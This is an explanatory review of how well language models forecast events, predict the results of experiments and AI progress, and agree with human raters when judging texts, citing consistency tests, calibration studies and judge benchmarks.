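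### Probabilities that contradict each other

Some errors are visible before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and, when asked separately, gives 0.45 to the event not happening. The two should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.15. A trader who bought at these prices would pay $0.70 for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.45 for one that pays $1 if it does not. The trader would spend $1.15 and get back exactly $1, losing $0.15 whatever happened.

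Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten such rules into tests. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that adjusts its prices as people trade. For probabilities p for an event and q for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This formula gives 0.024 for the pair 0.70 and 0.45, less than $0.15 because the prices move against the trader. It penalizes contradictions near 0 and 1 more heavily. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.010, while 0.99 and 0.11 score 0.057, although both pairs add up to 1.10. Paleka and colleagues counted a test as failed if it scored 0.01 or more.

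The table gives results for five of the rules. Each cell has one figure for questions from forecasting platforms and one for questions written from news articles. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini. The correlations are across a range of model forecasters from 2024, and a positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Rule | Failure rate (platforms / news) | Correlation with Brier score (platforms / news) |
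|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |

o1-mini failed the negation and rewording tests about equally often. This suggests that many of its failures came from answers that changed with the wording, and that it did not particularly misunderstand the word "not".

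The rule about conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores. This is the highest of many correlations, so luck probably inflated it, but a similar rule with three events also did well, at 0.78 and 0.75. All ten rules together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so much of the relationship may reflect that better models are better at both tasks.

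Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the first two tests in the table. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. This made the answers more consistent on the rules the program used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

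Newer models do well on easier versions of these tests. On Prophet Arena, all 21 model versions scored at least 0.993 out of 1 for giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 1. They scored between 0.90 and 0.999 for following rules such as never giving a Bitcoin price above $220,000 a higher probability than one above $200,000. These tests are easier because the models forecast all of an event's outcomes together and could make the probabilities consistent, while Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately. Even the older GPT-4o scored 0.994 on the first test.

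Training can make a model's long-range forecasts more consistent. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on about 50,000 forecasting questions, then tested it on Paleka and colleagues' long-range questions, which resolve by 2028. Its inconsistency fell by 44% on the trading measure and by 19% on a statistical one.

### Hedging and overconfidence

A forecaster hedges if its probabilities are too close to 0.5, and is overconfident if they are too close to 0 or 1. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, and they correct for this by moving forecasts away from 0.5. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports similar caution in markets that resolved Yes, where most models gave lower probabilities than the market price.

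However, any caution looks like a mistake when only markets that resolved Yes are considered. Suppose 90 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 0.99 each time does better on those 90 than one who says 0.90, but worse over all 100, with a Brier score of 0.098 against 0.090 (lower is better). On all of Prophet Arena's events, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.041 to 0.067 for the five models in the table of reasoning scores and 0.069 for the market price, so the models' caution may have been justified.

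Other models were clearly miscalibrated. DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration gap of 0.165 and a Brier score of 0.303, worse than always answering 0.5. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, had a gap of 0.030. The two differed most on forecasts below 0.1 or above 0.9, where o3 was almost always right.

Metaculus found signs of the same problem in its autumn 2025 survey of bot developers. Among the winning bots, the practice most strongly associated with better results was capping extreme probabilities (r = 0.48, p = 0.005). Under a logarithmic score, replacing a forecast of 0.999 with 0.97 lowers the score by 3 points if the event happens and raises it by 340 if it does not. The cap therefore improves the average score if such forecasts are wrong more often than about once in 116 cases. The survey cannot show that capping caused the better results, since developers careful enough to cap their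 forecasts may also do other things well.

Models may also lean towards Yes. In another Prophet Arena experiment, the researchers asked for the probabilities of Yes and No in separate prompts, then averaged the first with 1 minus the second. With the earlier answers of 0.70 for Yes and 0.45 for No, this gives (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625. The method improved calibration for four of the five models and the Brier score for a different set of four. With only 100 events, the Brier score improvements of 0.002 to 0.008 could be due to chance.

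Corrections made after the fact can improve calibration, but they add no knowledge about individual events because they cannot distinguish between questions to which the model gave the same probability. A correction for hedging also makes an overconfident model's forecasts worse. If events to which a model gives 0.90 happen 80% of the time, doubling the log-odds moves the forecast to 0.988 and worsens the expected Brier score from 0.170 to 0.195. Developers therefore need to fit the correction to each model's past forecasts and check it again when they change models.

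Training can also make a model hedge. Chandak and colleagues had their model give a short answer and a probability q that the answer was correct. One version of the reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average, even if q is calibrated. This gave the model little incentive to guess, and in about 40% of cases it answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero. With an extra point for a correct answer, the same guess earns 0.11 on average, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, because the reward no longer penalized overstated probabilities.

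### Conditional questions

People who make decisions often want to know how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reported in November 2026, after talking to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute had tested models on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand them.

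Models may confuse the probability of B if A happens with the probability that both happen. Suppose A has a probability of 0.4, and B has a probability of 0.5 if A happens. The probability of both is then 0.2, and a model that confuses the two would answer 0.2 to the conditional question instead of 0.5. This could explain o1-mini's high failure rate on the conditional rule, but so could answers that vary between prompts.

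There is no newer accuracy result yet. The researchers told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that models are probably still worse than top superforecasters, but they would not guess how models compare with an average smart person. They expected results from a new benchmark within a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a weekly dashboard, shows models' estimates of how the risk of various catastrophes would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Such forecasts are hard to check because catastrophes are rare and a conditional forecast can only be scored if its condition comes true.

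Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Alexander gives the example of an election and the economy. With invented numbers, suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before the vote, and the election result has no effect on whether a recession follows. In a weak economy, the opposition wins 80% of the time and a recession follows 60% of the time. In a strong economy, the figures are 20% and 10%. The probability of a recession is then 50% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, because a weak economy makes both an opposition win and a recession more likely.

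A forecaster could compare cases with the same prior economy, and a model can make many more such comparisons than a person. The institute is testing this approach in *Freeciv*, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, and see the effect, which is impossible with a real election.

### What search and newer models have changed

The AIA Forecaster scored better with search, which suggests that search has reduced errors caused by missing information. Search may also correct false memories, but only if the model searches even when it has an answer from memory. The memory study tested models without search, so it did not measure how often this happens.

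Newer systems also make fewer errors overall, and by summer 2026 the bot team in the contests reported by Wilson had almost caught up with the professional forecasters. That result does not show which errors became rarer, and a team's median can hide mistakes that individual bots still make. De Neufville writes that forecasting agents "now understand probabilities add to 100%". This fits the Prophet Arena results, but it is one forecaster's impression.

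Models from 2026 still have confident false memories, although how much these harm forecasts is uncertain. Xu and colleagues still list calibration among the field's challenges, especially when new questions differ from those used to develop a system. The only evidence that models have improved on conditional questions is expert opinion. The studies of slow reactions to late news and of misleading headlines tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether current systems still make those mistakes.

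## Predicting the results of experiments and research

A randomized experiment can show what an intervention causes, which a conditional forecast often cannot. But experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers want to know in advance which ones are worth running. Several studies have therefore tested whether models, and sometimes human experts, can predict the results of experiments. Temporal leakage is a risk here too, since a model's training data may include the published results.

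### Neuroscience abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 test items that neuroscientists made from recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item has two versions of an abstract with the same background and methods. One version gives the real finding and the other an altered but plausible one, so guessing which is real would be right 50% of the time.

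For comparison, 171 neuroscientists read both versions online and chose one. According to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), researchers computed each version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Models averaged 81% accuracy and the neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues tuned on neuroscience papers, reached 86%.

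Luo and colleagues checked for memorized abstracts by comparing each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, and found no sign of memorization. The format may still favour models. Scientists write abstracts after they know the result, so the background can hint at the finding, and odd wording can reveal the altered version. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* found that models trained on reversed text also did well, so a high score does not require reading an abstract as a scientist would.

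### Survey experiments and the size of an effect

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), a working paper, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the true effects in 70 survey experiments. The final version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments were preregistered and used nationally representative US samples. GPT-4 simulated how such a sample would respond in each condition, and the researchers took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect.

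GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Correlations with the actual results also stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes.

Predictions can correlate highly with the actual results and still be much too large. Suppose four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 4 percentage points, and a model predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is 1.0, because multiplying every prediction by three does not change it. But the average squared error is 30, compared with 7.5 for predicting no effect every time.

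These predictions would still help a campaign choose the best message, but they would mislead anyone deciding whether the message is worth its cost or how many people an experiment needs. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who expects three times the true effect will recruit only a ninth of the people needed. Dividing the predictions by three would correct them, but researchers can learn the right divisor only from earlier experiments, and it may not hold for new ones.

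Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the actual effects than they did across 70 unrelated experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the weaker correlation is that a model can do well across unrelated experiments by picking out the topics that move opinion most, while in a megastudy it has to rank treatments that share an aim.

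### Direct forecasts of economic experiments

Newer models do much better at predicting effect sizes when researchers ask for them directly. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the plans that economists had registered before their studies, almost all of which were randomized trials. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to put different outcomes, such as school enrolment and shop purchases, on the same scale.

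The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of Astra's error comes from sampling noise, the chance difference between a trial's estimate and the true effect. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this noise, Astra's error fell to 0.015.

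Astra's forecasts were also only slightly exaggerated. When two forecasts differed by 0.10 SD, the reported effects differed by about 0.086 SD. Vivalt used both newer models and a different method from the GPT-4 simulations, so it is unclear which explains the difference. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 75% to 83%.

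To prevent leakage, Vivalt used only papers that appeared after each model's cutoff, searched for earlier disclosures in talks and abstracts, and asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but recognized some from papers Vivalt had already excluded. The models still beat the average-effect benchmark without the papers they forecast most accurately.

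The sample may be easier to predict than economics as a whole. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans and could use only about a tenth of the initial 14,103 questions, mostly because the papers did not report a matching number. The study also had no human forecasters, so it cannot show whether economists would have done better.

### Simulated participants

Other studies score only whether a model predicts the outcome or its direction correctly. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. They took the experiments from well-known economics papers, which may be in a model's training data. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues that used GPT-4 to rerun 154 psychology experiments. The reruns reproduced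 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups discussing a foreign-policy decision. In some groups, equal members deliberated and the median answer counted as the decision. In others, a leader decided after hearing advisers. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human experiments date from 2022, before the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model used in the main tests. One of the experiments also resembles a textbook problem about an epidemic.

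A model's simulated answers can be realistic even when the treatment effect it predicts is wrong (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Suppose 52% of real people support a policy, and 55% do after reading an argument for it. If the simulated figures are 54% and 53%, each is off by only two points, but the model predicts that the argument lowers support by one point when it actually raises it by three.

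### Competing ideas in AI research

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models predict which of two research ideas will score higher on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training). Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a program that retrieves related papers. The test set has 1,585 other pairs, from papers published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

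This system chose correctly in 77% of all pairs. On pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while 25 human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing. Frontier models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, also did no better than guessing, even with the same retrieval program. These models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy on unpublished ideas, whose results could not have been in any training data. It was 63.6%, down from 77% on the published pairs. Leakage may have helped on the published pairs, but the unpublished ideas may also have been harder or less like the training examples. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on pairs from public benchmark leaderboards.

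### Predicting the experts or the result

A model could score well just by predicting what experts would say. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts by models and experts with the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the true effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

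GPT-4's score of 0.89 does not show whether it had independent knowledge or imitated the experts. A model that only reproduced the experts' combined forecast would have scored 0.87, but these two scores are compatible with any correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the experts' from 0.55 to almost 1. Cases where GPT-4 and the experts disagree would help distinguish the two explanations.

The models' lead on BrainBench does not rule out imitation, because 63% is the average for individual neuroscientists. If nine such people made independent errors, their majority would be right about 79% of the time, close to the models' 81%. A model that only reproduced the field's consensus could therefore beat most individuals. Real experts share some errors, so their majority would probably be right less often than 79%. Wen and colleagues have stronger evidence against imitation, because imitating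 experts who do no better than guessing could not produce 64.4% accuracy.

### Forecasts of AI progress

A model that predicts expert opinion will be wrong when the experts are wrong. Skilled people and models have both underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, many of them from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

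The table adds results from an earlier survey scored in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics, LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, Cybench tests cybersecurity, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success.

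| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | Survey median | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
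| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

However, the survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath in 2025, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

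Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median expert probability of 60% that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 still put the chance for that year at 5%.

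On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day.

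### How much one miss shows

One miss is some evidence against the forecasters, though it does not refute a 5% forecast. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that events these forecasters put at 5% happen 25% of the time, and a 90% chance that they happen 5% of the time. The solution is five times as likely under the first hypothesis, so the observer should raise the probability of that hypothesis from 10% to about 36%.

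The Riemann proof hardly counts as a second miss, because the 5% forecast had already failed in September and both proofs reflect the same unexpected progress in mathematics. The other low forecasts in Todd's list partly share that cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors, but they do show that the problem extends beyond a single question. Todd names the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics, but one correct prediction could be luck and does not show that Schmidt is a reliable forecaster.

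Whether a forecast missed can depend on how the question defines "solved". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains his forecast of 2% by 2027. The panel's question required the Clay institute to recognize the solution, which it does only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof from late 2026 cannot count before late 2028. Mayland's forecast may therefore turn out well even though AI has solved the mathematics. The 5% forecast missed only if its question counted a correct proof without that recognition.

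Mayland gave 40% for 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%. These forecasts have not yet resolved. The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium Problem solved before 2026, and the Clay institute took seven years to recognize its solution. A similar delay would make the 2030 question resolve No.

Alexander reports that some experts do not think forecasters have a special problem predicting AI progress. Settling the matter would require scoring all of the forecasters' low-probability predictions about AI, including the forgotten ones about events that never happened.

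## Agreement between model judges and human raters

Researchers can check a forecast about an experiment against its result, but they can check most judgments of a text only against what people think of the same text. The best-known test of this kind is MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built in 2023. The models they tested are long out of date, but newer studies still use MT-Bench's human votes and its method of measuring agreement.

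### MT-Bench and the human ceiling

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided equally among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, models write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 and 58 people then compared pairs of answers, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. The table shows percent agreement on the answers to the opening questions.

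| Comparison | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Chance | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. This does not make it a better judge than a person, because a judge only has to pick the more popular answer to get this result. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a judge that picks A agrees with 70% of people.

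No judge can agree with more than 70% of people on this pair, because the other 30% disagree with the more popular verdict. A judge reaches this limit, called the human ceiling, by always giving the majority's verdict, so the third row of the table estimates the ceiling on MT-Bench. GPT-4 was 5 points below that estimate without ties and 15 points below it with ties. The estimate is somewhat too high, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

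Agreement also depends on how much the models being compared differ in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better. A developer testing whether a new version of a model improves on the last one is usually comparing close matches, so agreement will usually be lower than the overall 85%.

Leaving out ties can make a weak judge look almost as good as a strong one. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time and Claude-v1 84%, excluding ties. Including ties, the figures were 64% and 53%. Claude-v1's verdict often changed when the answers swapped places. Those cases counted as ties, so the comparison without ties ignores them.

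### A fairer human baseline

To see whether a model judge can replace a human rater, researchers can measure how well a person would do in the judge's place. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this with three sets of human ratings from software engineering, comparing each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters and gives small disagreements on a rating scale less weight than large ones.

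The ratings cover code summaries, code readability, and commit messages, which are the notes programmers write to describe a change. The judges are GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, the models that did best in the original studies.

| What the raters scored | Judge and panel median | Raters with one another | One rater and median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of code summaries, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
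| Content of code summaries, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

When the judge and a human rater are each compared with a panel median, the judge agrees less well in every row, although the gap on readability could be due to chance. The usual comparison sets the judge's agreement with the median against the raters' agreement with one another, and would put the judge ahead in the last two rows. It favors the judge because a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person's score.

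Newer models did not consistently score higher than GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.45 to 0.54 when judging how a commit message describes what changed, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4. They scored 0.60 to 0.64 when judging how it explains why, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. He et al. gave the newer models the prompts that had worked best for the older judges, so prompts written for the newer models might close some of the gap.

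Model judges appear strongest on the items that people dispute most. When all three raters gave a code summary different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. Much of this lead comes from selecting items on which these particular raters disagreed. If they score a summary 1, 3 and 5, a rater is on average 2 points from the median of the other two. A judge that picks a score from 1 to 5 at random would seem to do better, because it is on average only 1.2 points from the panel's median of 3.

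He and colleagues confirmed this by giving one human rater the judge's role and selecting the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater led by 0.48 on the Java summaries and 0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

### 21 judges on three benchmarks

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published the largest comparison of judges, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, with the correct answer in each pair labeled. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer marked as better. For 17 of the judges, the researchers repeated every comparison on MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with the answers in both orders.

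The table shows six of the judges. "Changed by order" is the share of pairs for which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Test-retest reliability is the alpha between repeated runs with the same prompt.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Changed by order (MT-Bench / JudgeBench) | Test-retest, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
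| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.5% / 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.8% / 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 7.7% / 25.3% | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11.4% / 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 12.2% / 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 18.9% / 36.7% | 0.992 |

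On MT-Bench, the correction for chance explains only about half of the gap between percent agreement and kappa. With two equally common labels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, but the reported kappa is 0.51. With three equally common labels, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement, almost the same as the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. Including ties in the kappa therefore probably lowers agreement from 85% to 67%, and the correction for chance then lowers it to a kappa of 0.51.

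RewardBench results support this explanation. The benchmark's labels include no ties, and Gemini's reported kappa of 0.90 is close to the 0.91 that its 95.6% agreement should give. On JudgeBench, agreement and kappa again seem to be calculated from different verdicts. Gemini has higher agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa, which would be very unlikely if both measures were calculated from the same items with roughly balanced labels.

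On MT-Bench, where the model judge's kappa was 0.51, two people agreed on 63% of the votes on opening questions and 67% of those on follow-ups, with ties included. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.51 for those rates. The best judges therefore agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, although they remain below the ceiling set by the majority.

**Preferences and correct answers.** The 21 judges differ little in how well they match human preferences on MT-Bench, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51. With 2,391 pairs, each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03, so many of the rankings could be due to chance. The judges differ much more on JudgeBench, which tests whether they pick the correct answer, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench.

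This makes sense if JudgeBench mainly tests whether the judge can work out the right answer. A stronger model can improve at that until it makes almost no mistakes, but people will still disagree about which blog post is better, however capable the model is. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better on JudgeBench in normal use.

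**Order and repetition.** Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when given the same prompt again, but swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench pairs. Norman and colleagues also report position bias, measured as how far one position's share of wins is from 50%. This measure can miss errors that cancel out, as when a judge wrongly favors the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Kimi K2.5's position bias was only 0.004, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on 9.5% of MT-Bench pairs.

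The position-bias figures may also partly reflect something other than position. Qwen's reported bias is 0.192, or 19.2 points, but if every verdict names a winner, changes on 18.9% of pairs can move the share of wins by at most 9.5 points. Tied verdicts or differences between the two sets of runs might explain the discrepancy. The share of verdicts that change is easier to interpret than the bias figure.

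Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. All 21 correlations were below 0.011, and the researchers suggest that judges' preference for long answers has become much less of a practical concern. The correlations are surprisingly small, though, because in 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length completely would typically show a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance.

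One possible reason is that the two orders cancelled each other out. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the first answer in one order and the second in the other. If the calculation did not reverse the length difference when the answers were swapped, the correlation would be close to zero even for this judge.

Even a correctly calculated correlation could not separate the effect of length from that of quality. Longer answers are sometimes better, so a fair judge may prefer them, and a biased judge may show no correlation if the longer answers in the test happen to be worse. A test of length bias has to vary length while keeping quality the same, or at least compare the judge's preferences with people's.

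### How agreement depends on the task

A model judge's good results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. A 2025 study by Bavaresco and colleagues, cited by Norman and colleagues, compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 language tasks, collected as JUDGE-BENCH (separate from JudgeBench). Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it.

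Model judges agree well with people when the criteria are clear. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge and six people decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. The judge's kappa with individual people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the judges. When deciding whether a proposed law was valid, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the experts' combined label, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91. Using the combined label slightly favors the judge in this comparison.

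Agreement is harder to reach on vaguer qualities. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated 300 responses for personality traits. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. For guardedness, it rose to 0.78 when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models, because errors on single responses partly cancel. So a judge can be good enough to compare models on a trait even if its ratings of single responses are unreliable.

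**Code.** *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges on choices developers made between two suggestions while working. Guessing would match the developer 50% of the time. Even excluding verdicts that changed with the order of the suggestions, the best judge matched the developer 68% of the time on code completions, 67% on chat responses and 56% on edits to existing code.

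Human annotators also found developers' choices hard to predict. On 30 examples of each kind, the annotators' majority vote matched the developer's choice for 83% of completions, 70% of chat responses and 67% of edits. With so few examples, the true rate for edits could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%, so it is unclear how much the model judges could improve there. A developer may prefer a suggestion because of a plan or team habit that isn't visible in the file.

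Mittal and colleagues also compared the response features that predicted the developers' choices with those that predicted the judges' choices. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. The tiny length correlations on MT-Bench may therefore not generalize to other settings.

In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students in health informatics rated 100 responses to people who believed health misinformation. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. The model judge agreed less with their average rating (0.55), even though an average should be easier to match than one person's ratings. The judge ranked the responses in a similar order to the students (a rank correlation of 0.72), so it may still help identify the better of two systems. Because the raters were students, these results don't show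 how well the judge would agree with medical doctors.

**Feedback on student programs.** The most lopsided results come from *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Overall, they recognized valid feedback over 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model.

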